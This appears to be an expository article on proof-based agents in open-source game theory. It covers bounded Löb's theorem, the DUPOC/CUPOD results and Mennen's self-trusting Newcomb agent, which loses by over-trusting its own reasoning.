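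No program, including PrudentBot, does best against every possible opponent, because an opponent can be written to reward any feature. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that PA proves will cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues hope that natural opponents are not like this, but they have no formal criterion that would exclude TrollBot.

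### Chicken

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and they can use a proof to reach it. Chicken is harder because the players want different outcomes. Each driver does best by going straight while the other swerves, but would rather swerve than crash. Barasz and colleagues noted that programs like FairBot turn any finite game between themselves into a coordination or bargaining problem, but left that problem open.

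The LessWrong post *Modal Chicken* described a program that swerves only if PA proves that its opponent will go straight. The post argued that this program swerves against a copy of itself, but readers found an error in the proof, and the two copies actually crash. Both copies must do the same thing, so if PA proved that one goes straight, both would swerve and PA would have proved a falsehood. If PA is sound, no such proof exists, so both go straight. One reader suggested calling the program BoldBot.

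CarefulBot then became the name of a program that swerves unless it can prove that the opponent will swerve. If its theory is sound, CarefulBot never crashes, because it goes straight only when the opponent will swerve. Two CarefulBots with the same theory both swerve, which is safe but leaves neither with the best payoff.

The result changes if one CarefulBot has a stronger theory than the other. Suppose Strong searches in PA+1 and Weak searches in PA. A reader of *Modal Chicken* argued informally that Strong should win, then began to doubt the argument. Löb's theorem completes it:

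1. Suppose Strong goes straight. It does so because its search succeeded, and PA can verify a successful search. PA therefore proves that Strong goes straight.
2. PA is consistent, so it does not also prove that Strong swerves. Weak finds no proof and swerves.
3. PA+1 can carry out steps 1 and 2, because it has the consistency of PA as an axiom. Strong goes straight exactly when PA+1 proves "Weak swerves". PA+1 therefore proves "if 'Weak swerves' is provable in PA+1, then Weak swerves".
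4. By Löb's theorem, PA+1 proves that Weak swerves. Strong finds the proof and goes straight.

For two BoldBots, the same argument applies with "swerve" and "go straight" exchanged, so the one with the stronger theory swerves and the one with the weaker theory wins. A stronger theory therefore helps a player that looks for proof that the other will give way, but hurts a player that looks for proof that the other won't. In the demand game, the powerful UDT agent is in BoldBot's position because it foresees a greedy demand and gives way.

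### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

No real program can search every PA proof, so Critch asked whether FairBot would still cooperate with itself if it gave up after proofs of k characters. It does when k is large enough. This is counterintuitive because each program seems to need a proof that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on, which would never fit within the limit. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them at first predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

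Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that the two programs cooperate if k is large enough. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k. *Suppose a theory proves, for all k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f(k) grows faster than the proof length needed to verify a proof of about log k characters, then the theory proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.* If the length needed for verification is proportional to the length of the proof being verified, f(k) = k grows much faster than required.

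The proof follows Löb's original one but also keeps track of proof lengths. It uses a statement S(k) that the theory proves equivalent to "if S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". The function g grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that verifying a proof of g(k) characters takes far fewer than f(k) characters.

1. Suppose S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. The theory can verify that proof and combine the result with S(k) to get a proof of p(k). For large k this proof fits within f(k), so by the hypothesis of the theorem p(k) is true.
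2. Step 1 establishes S(k) for every large k, and it does so in a single proof of fixed length.
3. To get a proof of S(k) for one particular k, it is enough to add a few lines containing that number, which takes about log k characters. For large k the result is shorter than g(k).
4. So S(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) characters, and by step 1, p(k) is true.

There is no regress, because one fixed proof covers all large k, with only the value of k to fill in. For FairBot, p(k) is "FairBot with limit k cooperates with itself". If this has a proof within k characters, FairBot cooperates, so the theorem applies with f(k) = k.

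Critch extends the result to any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof, within a suitable length limit, that the opponent will cooperate. The programs can have different code and different limits, as long as both limits are large enough, but the theorem does not give a minimum. Levine lists finding the minimum as an open problem and suggests a computer search for the smallest limit at which two specific programs start to cooperate.

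### DUPOC and CUPOD

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares two programs that search for proofs of at most k characters. DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with this limit on proof length. CUPOD(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", cooperates by default.

Soundness gives DUPOC and CUPOD different guarantees. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so nobody can exploit it. CUPOD never defects against a cooperator, so it never exploits anyone, but others can exploit it. If its proofs are limited to 10 characters, for instance, CUPOD cannot prove that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

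Two CUPODs defect against each other for large k, even though CUPOD looks like the friendlier program. Let p(k) be the statement "CUPOD(k) defects against itself". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, CUPOD finds it and defects, which makes p(k) true. The theory can prove this implication from the code, so by the bounded Löb theorem such a proof exists once k is large enough. Both programs find it and defect, and each gets 1. The same theorem makes two DUPOCs cooperate, because they search for a proof of cooperation instead of defection.

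If k is too small for any such proof, each CUPOD cooperates by default and gets 2. More computing power therefore makes this pair worse off, although neither program proves anything false.

The outcome of DUPOC against CUPOD was harder to establish. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. A symmetry argument does not prove this. If the programs were exact mirror images, they would have to make opposite moves, and soundness would rule out the case where DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. But the proof checker inside each program does not swap the two actions, so as far as anyone knew, a proof about cooperation might just fit within the limit while the matching proof about defection did not.

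Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, close this gap with a theory that treats the two actions alike. It consists of PA, two symbols for the actions, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DUPOC(k) into CUPOD(k), so when the two programs meet, their searches either both succeed or both fail.

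If both searches succeeded, DUPOC would have a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD would defect. The theory is sound, so this cannot happen. For every k, both searches fail, and by default DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. With the payoffs used here, the outcomes for large k are as follows, listing the left program's payoff first.

| | against DUPOC | against CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
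| CUPOD | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

A player choosing between these two programs should submit DUPOC, whichever one the opponent submits. The proof settles the conjecture for this symmetric theory. But Critch and colleagues meant the conjecture to cover any theory that meets a short list of conditions, and the proof does not automatically apply to one that encodes the two actions differently.

### A refuted example and a machine-checked library

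Duclaux and colleagues also correct a mistake about DIMCID, a program that Critch and colleagues had defined. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and cooperates otherwise. Critch and colleagues gave its game against CooperateBot as an exercise, marked it "easy", and answered that both cooperate. In fact DIMCID defects against every opponent once its limit is large enough:

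1. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. Then "I cooperate" is false, so "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true whatever the opponent does, and it also has a short proof.
2. DIMCID finds this proof and defects. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect.
3. By the bounded Löb theorem, such a proof exists, and DIMCID defects.

The mistake comes from the material conditional, which is true whenever its "if" part is false and which also caused a problem for proof-based UDT. The mistake does DIMCID no harm against CooperateBot, where it gets 3. But it gets only 1 against DUPOC, which defects because it can find no proof that DIMCID cooperates. This result answers another question that Critch and colleagues had left open.

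Duclaux and colleagues checked all these results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. An earlier Lean library covered Barasz and colleagues' programs with unlimited searches, but not programs with length limits. The new library has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents, and adds no axioms to Lean's standard three. It also removes Critch and colleagues' assumption that a theory can verify a proof of length k with another proof of length proportional to k. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is enough. The argument only verifies proofs that are very short compared with the limit, so the verifying proofs still fit well within it.

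The library includes a PrudentBot that makes both of its checks in the same theory, with the same limit k. It still defects against CooperateBot and gets 3. Nobody knows whether it cooperates with DUPOC or with a copy of itself, because it must first prove that its opponent's search fails. The original PrudentBot used the stronger theory PA+1 for this step. The bounded version instead needs a short proof, in its own theory, that the theory has no contradiction of up to about k symbols. Gödel's theorem does not forbid such a proof, since for any fixed length the theory can prove this by checking every candidate. But it is unknown whether the proof can be as short as about k symbols. If the proofs PrudentBot needs fit within its limit, it and its opponent cooperate in both games. Otherwise, both players defect in each.

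## 2016: an agent that conditions on its own soundness in Newcomb's problem

Two agents in this line of work fall short because they cannot establish that some theory is consistent. The bounded PrudentBot needs a short proof of consistency. In LaVictoire's *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, the agent that reasons in PA gets $1,000 because PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent. Most mathematicians are nearly certain that ZFC is consistent, but an agent that acts only on proofs cannot use that near-certainty.

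In 2016 Alex Mennen proposed an agent that assigns probabilities to logical claims, including the claim that the predictor's theory is consistent, and takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The proposal appeared in *An Approach to the Agent Simulates Predictor Problem*, a post on a forum run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which announced it in its newsletter of 13 May (MIRI, 2016). In the comments, Mennen worked out that such an agent might take both boxes if it trusted its own reasoning enough.

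### Probabilities for logical claims

Someone who has not tested whether a random 300-digit number is prime can reasonably give it about 1 chance in 690, because roughly 1 in 690 numbers of that size is prime. A long enough computation would settle the question, but observing the outside world would not help. Textbook probability theory cannot represent this *logical uncertainty* because it gives every theorem probability 1, so a reasoner that obeyed it would already know whether the number is prime.

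In May 2016 there was no standard way to assign logical probabilities. MIRI's newsletter announced two new papers, "Uniform Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", that split the task into separate subproblems. Mennen assumed some source of logical probabilities and considered what an agent should do with them.

The agent scores each action by the evidential rule, E[U | a]. It now assigns probabilities to its own output, the predictor's forecast and the consistency of the predictor's theory, so it can treat its choice as evidence about the forecast even though both are facts of logic.

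In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has enough computing power to work out the forecast, and which choice scores higher depends on whether it has done so yet. Suppose it has not, and is 99% confident that the forecast will match its choice. One-boxing then scores 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and two-boxing scores 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000. Once the agent has simulated the predictor, two-boxing scores $1,000 more, as in Drescher's version. The agent therefore has to settle on one box before it learns the forecast, and early enough for a weaker predictor to follow its reasoning. Mennen took this second constraint into account when answering readers.

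One reader raised a variant in which the agent must also output a simulation of the predictor, so it cannot skip the calculation. Mennen replied that the agent would have to look for ways to divide its output into parts and consider each separately, starting while the predictor could still simulate it. It could then commit to one box before doing the calculation. It would need a rule of thumb for which divisions to consider and how much computing power to spend on each. Mennen did not find this alarming because he had intended the algorithm as the simplest one that behaves correctly for good reasons, not as a finished general theory.

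But Mennen later saw that if the agent had to prove that it would output the correct simulation, it would be proving that its own future reasoning works, which runs into the limits on self-trust. A possible fix was to hand the simulation to a subroutine that is easier to reason about. Mennen had no good answer to another variant, in which the simulation serves as a key.

### Why two-boxing could look like good news

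Part of the proposal concerns a predictor with more computing power and stronger axioms than the agent. The agent cannot simulate this predictor, so it never learns the forecast and cannot lose the million in the way Drescher described. It seems to have every reason to one-box, because the predictor's theory is probably consistent, so the forecast is probably right.

A reader doubted that the algorithm would always one-box here, even if the agent thought the predictor's axioms were probably consistent, and asked for a clean proof. Mennen had none. The post had mentioned the worry as a possible concern, and Mennen now thought it more serious. The agent might reason as follows:

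1. Suppose I two-box. Then either I have made a mistake or the predictor's theory is inconsistent.
2. I am a very good reasoner, so a mistake is much the less likely of the two.
3. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including that I one-box. The predictor will find such a proof and fill the opaque box whatever I do.
4. So if I two-box, I can expect very nearly $1,001,000. If I one-box, I cannot get more than $1,000,000.

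The agent concludes that it should two-box.

Step 1 holds because a predictor with a consistent theory would foresee two-boxing and leave the opaque box empty, and an agent that reasons well would not choose $1,000 over $1,000,000. Step 3 assumes that the predictor fills the box whenever it finds a proof of one-boxing, without checking whether it can also prove the opposite.

The inference in the first two steps would be sensible for a bystander who knew the agent to be an excellent reasoner and heard that it had taken both boxes. The bystander might well conclude that the agent had found a contradiction in the predictor's axioms. The agent draws the same conclusion about itself before it has acted. It has found no contradiction, but it takes both boxes because an agent like itself would do so only if the axioms were contradictory.

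### How much self-trust is too much

The argument depends on how the agent's two doubts compare. Let i be the probability that the agent two-boxes and the predictor's theory is inconsistent. Let e be the probability that the agent two-boxes by mistake when the theory is consistent. Two-boxing pays $1,001,000 in the first case and $1,000 in the second, so

E[U | two-box] = (1,001,000 × i + 1,000 × e) / (i + e) = 1,000 + 1,000,000 × i / (i + e).

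One-boxing pays $1,000,000 if the box is full. Two-boxing therefore scores higher when i / (i + e) is above 0.999, or equivalently when e is below i / 999.

When i is one in a million, the agent two-boxes if e is below about one in a billion. The table shows how its choice changes with e and how much it receives if the predictor's theory is in fact consistent.

| Chance of two-boxing by mistake (e) | Chance of an inconsistent theory, given two-boxing | Score of two-boxing | Agent takes | Agent gets |
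|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 50% | $501,000 | one box | $1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.01% | $991,099 | one box | $1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 99.99% | $1,000,900 | both boxes | $1,000 |
| 0 | 100% | $1,001,000 | both boxes | $1,000 |

Before it finishes deliberating, an agent in any of these rows can be more than 99.999% confident that it will one-box. That confidence doesn't affect the score of two-boxing, which depends only on the rare cases where the agent takes both boxes. Greater confidence in the predictor doesn't help by itself either. If i falls from one in a million to one in a billion, the threshold for e falls to one in a trillion. If the agent becomes surer of both the predictor and itself, so that i and e shrink by the same factor, e stays on the same side of the threshold.

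For the same reason, a better source of logical probabilities would not be enough for the clean proof. A good source might guarantee that i and e both become very small as the agent thinks for longer, but the decision depends on their ratio, which can take any value even as both shrink towards zero.

The threshold also depends on the money at stake. If the transparent box holds m and the opaque box holds M or nothing, two-boxing scores higher when

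e < i × m / (M − m).

The agent has to doubt itself more to one-box when the transparent box holds more money. With $100,000 in that box, it one-boxes only if it thinks a mistake is at least a ninth as likely as an inconsistent theory. With $500,000, it must think a mistake is at least as likely as an inconsistent theory.

### Full self-trust

An agent that conditions on its own soundness scores each action as if a mistake were impossible. In this problem, it assumes that it does not two-box by mistake, which has the same effect as setting e to zero. Two-boxing then scores $1,001,000 for any i above zero, so an agent that gives the predictor's theory a one-in-a-trillion chance of being inconsistent two-boxes as readily as one that gives it an even chance. A predictor with a consistent theory and enough computing power foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

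The agent cannot get rid of i by proving that the predictor's stronger theory is consistent, for the same reason that PA cannot prove ZFC consistent. If i and e were both zero, the score of two-boxing would be undefined, because the agent would be conditioning on something it considers impossible.

Mennen noted that the agent cannot completely rule out a mistake either, for reasons that go back to Löb's theorem. But an agent that uses probabilities should be able to assign a mistake as low a probability as it likes, and in this problem a high enough degree of self-trust is as bad as full self-trust.

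Mennen's agent can lose the million even when it trusts the predictor's theory almost completely, because it trusts itself even more. This differs from LaVictoire's PA agent, which loses the million because it cannot trust the predictor's theory.

### An act that refutes the trust behind it

If the predictor's theory is consistent, as the agent believes with near-certainty, then two-boxing is a mistake. The agent gave this mistake a probability of less than one in a billion, and that low probability led it to two-box, so the mistake was not bad luck.

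Mennen objected that an agent reasoning this way would be wrong to trust itself highly, whereas a designer wants an agent that can correctly trust itself highly. An agent with slightly more doubt, say with e at 1 in 100 million, takes one box and so makes no mistake. Its good behaviour would justify more self-trust than it has, but if it adopted that extra trust, it would two-box and the trust would no longer be justified.

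The agent might seem able to escape by noticing that it has found no contradiction and is about to two-box only because it is following the four steps above. It would follow them whether or not the predictor's theory was consistent, so following them is no evidence of an inconsistency. If it assigns a probability of one in a million to an inconsistency, two-boxing for this reason has an expected value of $1,000 + $1,000,000 × 0.000001 = $1,001.

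That correction is right, but it requires the agent to admit that it might accept a bad argument. Following the four steps when the theory is consistent is one way to two-box by mistake, so its probability belongs in e. If the agent counts it properly, e is large and the agent one-boxes. But an agent that trusts itself highly already assumes it almost never accepts bad arguments, so it treats its inclination to two-box as evidence that its argument for doing so is good.

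The agent could also learn this from experience if it played many times. If it two-boxed and found the box empty, it would know that the predictor had not filled the box automatically, and so that it had made a mistake. It would presumably raise e and one-box in the next round. But a long run of sound decisions after that would give it reason to lower e again, and the rule does not stop e from falling back below i / 999.

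### Why this is not a spurious counterfactual

The reader who asked for a proof suspected that the agent might act on a spurious counterfactual. The wiki entry *Spurious Counterfactuals* defines these as misleadingly low evaluations of an action that are provable only because they are self-fulfilling. Suppose an agent knows that it will go left. The statement "if I go right, I get −10" is then true, because its "if" part is false. Believing the statement makes the agent go left, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove the statement without any other evidence for it. It then goes left and never finds out what it would have got by going right.

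A commenter then asked whether the reader had meant the reverse, with one-boxing as the evidence of inconsistency. In that version, the agent would correctly believe that the predictor's axioms were probably consistent, but also that they would turn out to be inconsistent if it one-boxed, so it would two-box. Mennen's answer kept two-boxing as the evidence, as the reader had originally described, and gave the four-step argument about two-boxing. Mennen later edited the answer to add that this was not actually a spurious counterfactual.

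A spurious counterfactual undervalues an action that the agent then avoids, which is possible because the condition "if I go right" is false. Mennen's agent instead overvalues the action it takes. It correctly values one-boxing at about $1,000,000. Its estimate for two-boxing is an ordinary conditional probability, calculated correctly from two events that it considers unlikely but possible, but one of the inputs, the value of e, is wrong. The low estimate for going right is never tested because it leads the agent to avoid going right, whereas the high estimate for two-boxing leads Mennen's agent to open the box and find it empty.

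Proof-based UDT avoids spurious proofs about its own actions through the order in which it searches and acts, provided that PA is consistent. A similar safeguard would not help Mennen's agent, because the agent has made no faulty inference for it to block. Switching from proofs to probabilities does not solve the problem either, and the LessWrong post *A Possible Resolution to Spurious Counterfactuals* makes the same point about the older problem of spurious proofs. The post argues that an agent should not infer the value of a choice from the fact of having made it, because a choice that is right in the circumstances where the agent can imagine making it may not be good now. This applies to both errors, and it accurately describes step 2 of the two-boxing argument.

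### If an inconsistent predictor leaves the box empty

The two-boxing argument works only if the inconsistent predictor fills the box, as Mennen pointed out. An inconsistent theory proves both that the agent one-boxes and that it two-boxes, so the prediction depends on the predictor's rule for using these proofs. A predictor that fills the box whenever it can prove one-boxing will fill it, but one that leaves the box empty whenever it can prove two-boxing will not.

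With the second kind of predictor, two-boxing pays $1,000 whether the theory is consistent or not. The values of i and e no longer affect the calculation. One-boxing pays $1,000,000 if the theory is consistent and nothing otherwise, so the agent one-boxes unless it thinks the theory is almost certainly inconsistent.

Self-trust even helps here. If the theory were inconsistent, one-boxing would pay nothing and an agent that reasoned well would prefer the $1,000. So an agent that trusts itself can take its own one-boxing as a sign that the theory is consistent and the box is full. The inference has the same form as the one that led the other agent to two-box, but this agent gets a million dollars.

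Some predictors might either fill the box or leave it empty, for example by acting on whichever proof they find first. Let f be the probability that an inconsistent predictor fills the box. An agent with full self-trust values two-boxing at $1,000 + $1,000,000 × f. It values one-boxing at very nearly $1,000,000, as long as it thinks the theory is very probably consistent. The agent therefore two-boxes only if f is above roughly 0.999. If f is one half, it values two-boxing at $501,000 and takes one box.

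Self-trust is thus harmful only with predictors that respond to a contradiction in one particular way. This limits the argument but gives the agent little protection, since the agent does not choose its predictor. The rule behind LaVictoire's lemma, to fill the box if there is a proof of one-boxing, is also the most natural one to write down. Someone who wanted the agent to lose the million could choose a predictor of that kind.

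### The cost of trusting oneself less

The obvious repair is to keep e above i / 999. When i is one in a million, the agent only has to admit one mistake in a billion, but Mennen expected terrible consequences in problems that involve a sequence of decisions. An agent that carries out a plan over many steps relies on its later decisions being good. If it expects them to be worse than they will be, it will turn down plans it could have completed.

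The size of the loss depends on i and on the stakes. Suppose the predictor reasons from axioms that the agent finds less convincing, so that i is 1 in 100, and the transparent box holds $100,000. The agent then one-boxes only if e is at least 1 in 900. Suppose e is 1 in 900 and the agent expects the same error rate in its other decisions. It is offered a plan of 1,000 steps that pays $1,000,000 if every step is right and nothing otherwise. The agent puts its chance of success at (1 − 1/900)^1000, or about 33%, so it will give up the plan for a guaranteed $400,000. If it would have made no mistakes, doubting its own soundness has cost it $600,000.

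The agent could use different error rates for different decisions, and doubt itself only when a predictor with stronger axioms has forecast what it will decide. It would need to recognise these cases in advance. A long plan that involves other reasoners may contain many of them, and the agent would then doubt its later steps again.

Building in deliberate mistakes would have drawbacks too. Suppose the agent two-boxed at random once in a million decisions. If the predictor could not foresee these slips, it would always forecast one-boxing and fill the box, so each slip would pay $1,001,000 and make two-boxing look better. The slips have the intended effect only if the predictor can foresee them, for instance because the agent takes its random numbers from a formula in its own code. The agent then loses $999,000 with each slip. That averages about $1 per decision in Newcomb's problem, but one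 slip may ruin a plan in which every step has to be right.

Mennen would have preferred to keep the agent's self-trust and replace the conditional expectation with something more counterfactual, but had no coherent way to specify this. The agent would ask what two-boxing would bring about, given what it now knows about the predictor, instead of what it would learn from finding that it had two-boxed. The later post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, prompted by a related puzzle called Troll Bridge, suggests that an agent should not compute its counterfactual expectations from its conditional ones, but leaves open how to construct them. The two kinds of expectation would still agree in every real situation but could differ in some hypothetical ones. An agent that one-boxes might then still assign a low value to two-boxing, whatever it would conclude about the predictor if it did two-box.

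The problem also disappears if the predictor restricts itself to a weaker theory. *Being legible to other agents by committing to using weaker reasoning systems* describes how a reasoner with a strong theory can limit itself to a weaker one that the other party can prove sound. If the predictor did this, i would fall to zero for an agent that had completed the proof. Two-boxing could then only be a mistake, and even an agent with very high self-trust would score it at $1,000.

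## The same rule between two players: one-sided and mutual prediction

An agent with full self-trust takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, however small the chance that the predictor's theory is inconsistent. A player can make the same mistake in a simple game with no formal theories or proofs, by scoring each action as if choosing it would be correct.

### Scoring each action in the world that suits it

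Let w stand for the facts that the agent's choice cannot change, such as a forecast that someone has already made, and let u(a, w) be the payoff of action a when the facts are w. An action is a *best reply* to w if no other action pays more when the facts are w. Suppose that, for this agent, sound reasoning always ends in a best reply. The score E[U | a, my reasoning is sound] is then

E[u(a, w) | the agent does a, and a is a best reply to w].

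When the agent scores an action a, it averages the payoff only over worlds in which a would not be a mistake. It therefore scores each action in a different set of worlds, and it takes the action with the highest average. The total probability of an action's set doesn't affect its score, as long as that probability is above zero.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard described this error in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992), long before anyone discussed it for programs. In his example, someone who is slow but always right at arithmetic has won prizes of $58 and $67. To collect, they must mark the correct total on a multiple-choice test that offers $110, $115, $120, $125 and $130. Because they know they are always right, they can accept "if I'm going to conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130", and the same for $125. They would rather have $130, so they mark $130 and get nothing,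 because the correct total is $125.

Gibbard traces the error to two readings of "if". On the epistemic reading, the sentence describes what to believe after learning that one will conclude $130, and it is reasonable. On the subjunctive reading, it describes what would happen if one marked $130, and it is false, because marking a box doesn't change the sum of 58 and 67. Gibbard thinks decisions should rest on the subjunctive reading, a view he takes from Robert Stalnaker and admits is controversial.

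An evidential decision theorist would dispute that general claim but does not have to mark $130. Marking $130 because it is the largest, before adding the numbers, is strong evidence of a mistake. The ordinary score E[U | a] accounts for the chance of that mistake, but the conditioned score does not.

### When soundness implies a best reply

Logical soundness alone does not make an agent's action a best reply, since the agent might prove nothing useful and fall back on a default. For the implication to hold, the agent has to meet several further requirements:

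- It acts only on a proof that its action is a best reply, and it carries out the action it has proved to be best.
- The proof compares the actions while holding the same facts fixed.
- The agent is right about every fact that affects the comparison, including any forecast and the other player's move.

The second requirement fails when the agent relies on material conditionals, because "if I took the other action, I would lose" may be true only because the agent won't take that action. One safeguard, called playing chicken with the universe (unrelated to the game of Chicken below), makes the agent take any action it can prove it won't take, so no such proof exists if its theory is consistent. Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* shows that, for a class of simple agents that know the order of their own proof search, this safeguard is the only way to guarantee the best action.

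The LessWrong post *Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* describes a case where the safeguard fails. An agent choosing between 5 and 10 pictures a number exactly when it is about to take it. Brain scans might let us prove that the agent will picture 5 without first proving that it will choose 5. If it chose 10, it would picture 10 instead of 5, contradicting that proof. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the agent could then prove that if it chose 10, it would get nothing. Each step is valid, but the reasoning leads the agent to take the smaller number.

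The third requirement is the hardest to meet in a game. Someone who correctly puts the chance of rain at 60% and takes an umbrella has reasoned well even if the day stays dry, but the umbrella was not a best reply to the actual weather. A player can likewise reason soundly from limited information and still misjudge the opponent. Soundness guarantees a best reply only if it includes being right about the opponent, and an agent can condition on being right without having any way to ensure it.

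The result also depends on which facts the agent holds fixed. In Mennen's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent holds fixed whether the predictor's theory is consistent and lets the forecast vary with its own choice. One-boxing is then the best reply to a consistent theory. If the agent instead held the contents of the opaque box fixed, two-boxing would be the best reply whether the box was full or empty. One-boxing would not be correct in any world, so its score would be undefined.

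### A bet that loses every round

The next two games are invented examples. In the first, an opponent predicts whether the agent will accept a bet, and then the agent decides. The opponent pays out whatever the agent wins and keeps whatever the agent loses.

| | Opponent predicted refusal | Opponent predicted acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts | +$10 | −$10 |
| Agent refuses | $0 | $0 |

Accepting is a best reply only if the opponent predicted refusal, so its conditioned score is +$10. Refusing is a best reply only if the opponent predicted acceptance, so its conditioned score is $0. A self-trusting agent accepts because accepting has the higher score. The opponent can work out the same two scores, so it predicts acceptance and collects $10 every round.

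If the agent knows that the forecasts are right 99% of the time, the ordinary evidential score of accepting is 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 10 = −$9.80, but the conditioned score is still +$10. The rule would stop recommending acceptance only if the agent were completely certain of the forecast, because "I accept, and accepting is correct" would then have probability zero.

For the same reason, the agent cannot learn from its losses. If it estimates the chance of a wrong forecast after n right ones as 1/(n + 2), a common rule of thumb, then after 998 losses its estimate is 1 in 1,000 and it has lost $9,980. The ordinary score of accepting has fallen to −$9.98, but the conditioned score has not changed. These losses are good evidence that the agent's reasoning about this bet is unsound, but the agent uses the conditioned score, which assumes the reasoning is sound.

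Accepting loses on average whenever the opponent's forecast is right more than half the time, because the expected payoff is 10 − 20R, where R is the probability that the forecast is right. Forecasting people this well looks feasible. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that a predictor using present-day technology could exploit ordinary statistical patterns well enough to set up a real Newcomb's problem, and that only near-perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts. A program that reveals its code and uses the conditioned score is even easier to forecast.

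The most similar published bet, from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), targets a different decision theory. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that it predicted the buyer would not take. If its predictions are right 75% of the time, the box the buyer takes holds 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so buying loses an average of 25 cents.

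A causal decision theorist buys anyway. The seller can have predicted the purchase of at most one box, so the buyer must think at least one box has a 50% or better chance of holding $3, which makes that box seem worth at least $1.50. The buyer uses this figure because its choice cannot change what is in the box, and it ignores that choosing a box is evidence that the box is empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the example to a series of offers that guarantees the causal decision theorist a loss.

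A self-trusting agent would also buy a box, but for a different reason. Buying a box is correct only if it holds $3, so an agent that assumes its choice is correct values each purchase at +$2. Refusing is never correct, since at least one box always holds $3. In the $10 bet, by contrast, the causal theorist has some protection. As it becomes inclined to accept, it should also come to expect that the opponent predicted acceptance, and it prefers to refuse once it considers that prediction more likely than not.

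### Chicken between two self-trusting players

Only the opponent predicts in the bet, but in Chicken each driver's best move depends on the other's, and both may try to predict. Each driver's payoffs are as follows.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3 | 1 |
| Go straight | 4 | 0 |

A self-trusting player expects a payoff of 4 from going straight, because going straight is a best reply only to a driver who swerves. It expects only 1 from swerving, which is a best reply only to a driver who goes straight. Two self-trusting players therefore both go straight and get 0, although each could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by swerving.

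The same player gets 4 against a predictor that foresees its move and makes the best reply, because the predictor swerves when it sees that the player will go straight. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (Heller and Winter, 2020) gives a general account of how a mistaken belief can help a player by serving as a commitment device. It proves that every game has an equilibrium in which one player is "strategically stubborn". The stubborn player never changes its belief about the opponent and always plays the move that would be best if it could commit first, excluding moves that are worse whatever the opponent does. The opponent has accurate beliefs and makes the best reply.

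According to Heller and Winter, the distortion helps only if the player is committed to its biased belief and the opponent responds to the behaviour that the belief causes. Two self-trusting drivers satisfy only the first condition. Their crash is also not an equilibrium in Heller and Winter's sense, because a driver who gave up the distortion would predict that the other won't swerve, swerve itself, and get 1 instead of 0. If a fraction x of all drivers are self-trusting and the rest are predictors that make the best reply, a self-trusting driver averages 4(1 − x). This is less than the 1 that swerving guarantees when more than three quarters of drivers are self-trusting.

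Gibbard also discusses a crash in Chicken, but the reasoning behind it is slightly different. His drivers assume that, whatever they do, the other will have foreseen it and will make the best reply. Each driver in effect acts as if it were moving first in full view, when in fact both move at once. Gibbard calls the resulting rule "silly" and contrasts it with the standard requirement of game theory:

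- On the standard requirement, the player supposes that the opponent makes its best reply to strategy X. No alternative may then pay more than X *against that same reply*.
- On the silly requirement, the player pairs every strategy with the opponent's best reply *to that particular strategy*. No alternative may then pay more than X.

The silly requirement assumes that the opponent is right, whereas self-trust assumes that the agent is. In Chicken the two assumptions give the same scores, because the best reply to going straight is to swerve, and vice versa. They give different scores in the bet, because the opponent's best reply to acceptance is to have predicted it.

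| | Score if the agent's choice is correct | Score if the opponent makes the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Bet: accept | +$10 | −$10 |
| Bet: refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Chicken: go straight | 4 | 4 |
| Chicken: swerve | 1 | 1 |

Self-trust gets the agent a good result from a predictor in Chicken because the predictor's best reply happens to be the one the agent wants. In the bet, the predictor's best reply hurts the agent, and the agent should have taken that risk into account.

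People seem to use the rule in the right-hand column in some games. Colman and Bacharach (1997) call it the Stackelberg heuristic, after the economic model in which one firm moves first. They call a game Stackelberg-soluble if the moves the heuristic recommends to the two players form an equilibrium, and prove that every game of common interests is soluble. *Stackelberg Reasoning in Mixed-Motive Games*, by Colman and Stirk, reports an experiment in which 100 people played all 12 basic types of game with two players and two moves each. In the nine soluble types, which include the Prisoner's Dilemma but not Chicken, players significantly preferred the moves the heuristic recommends.

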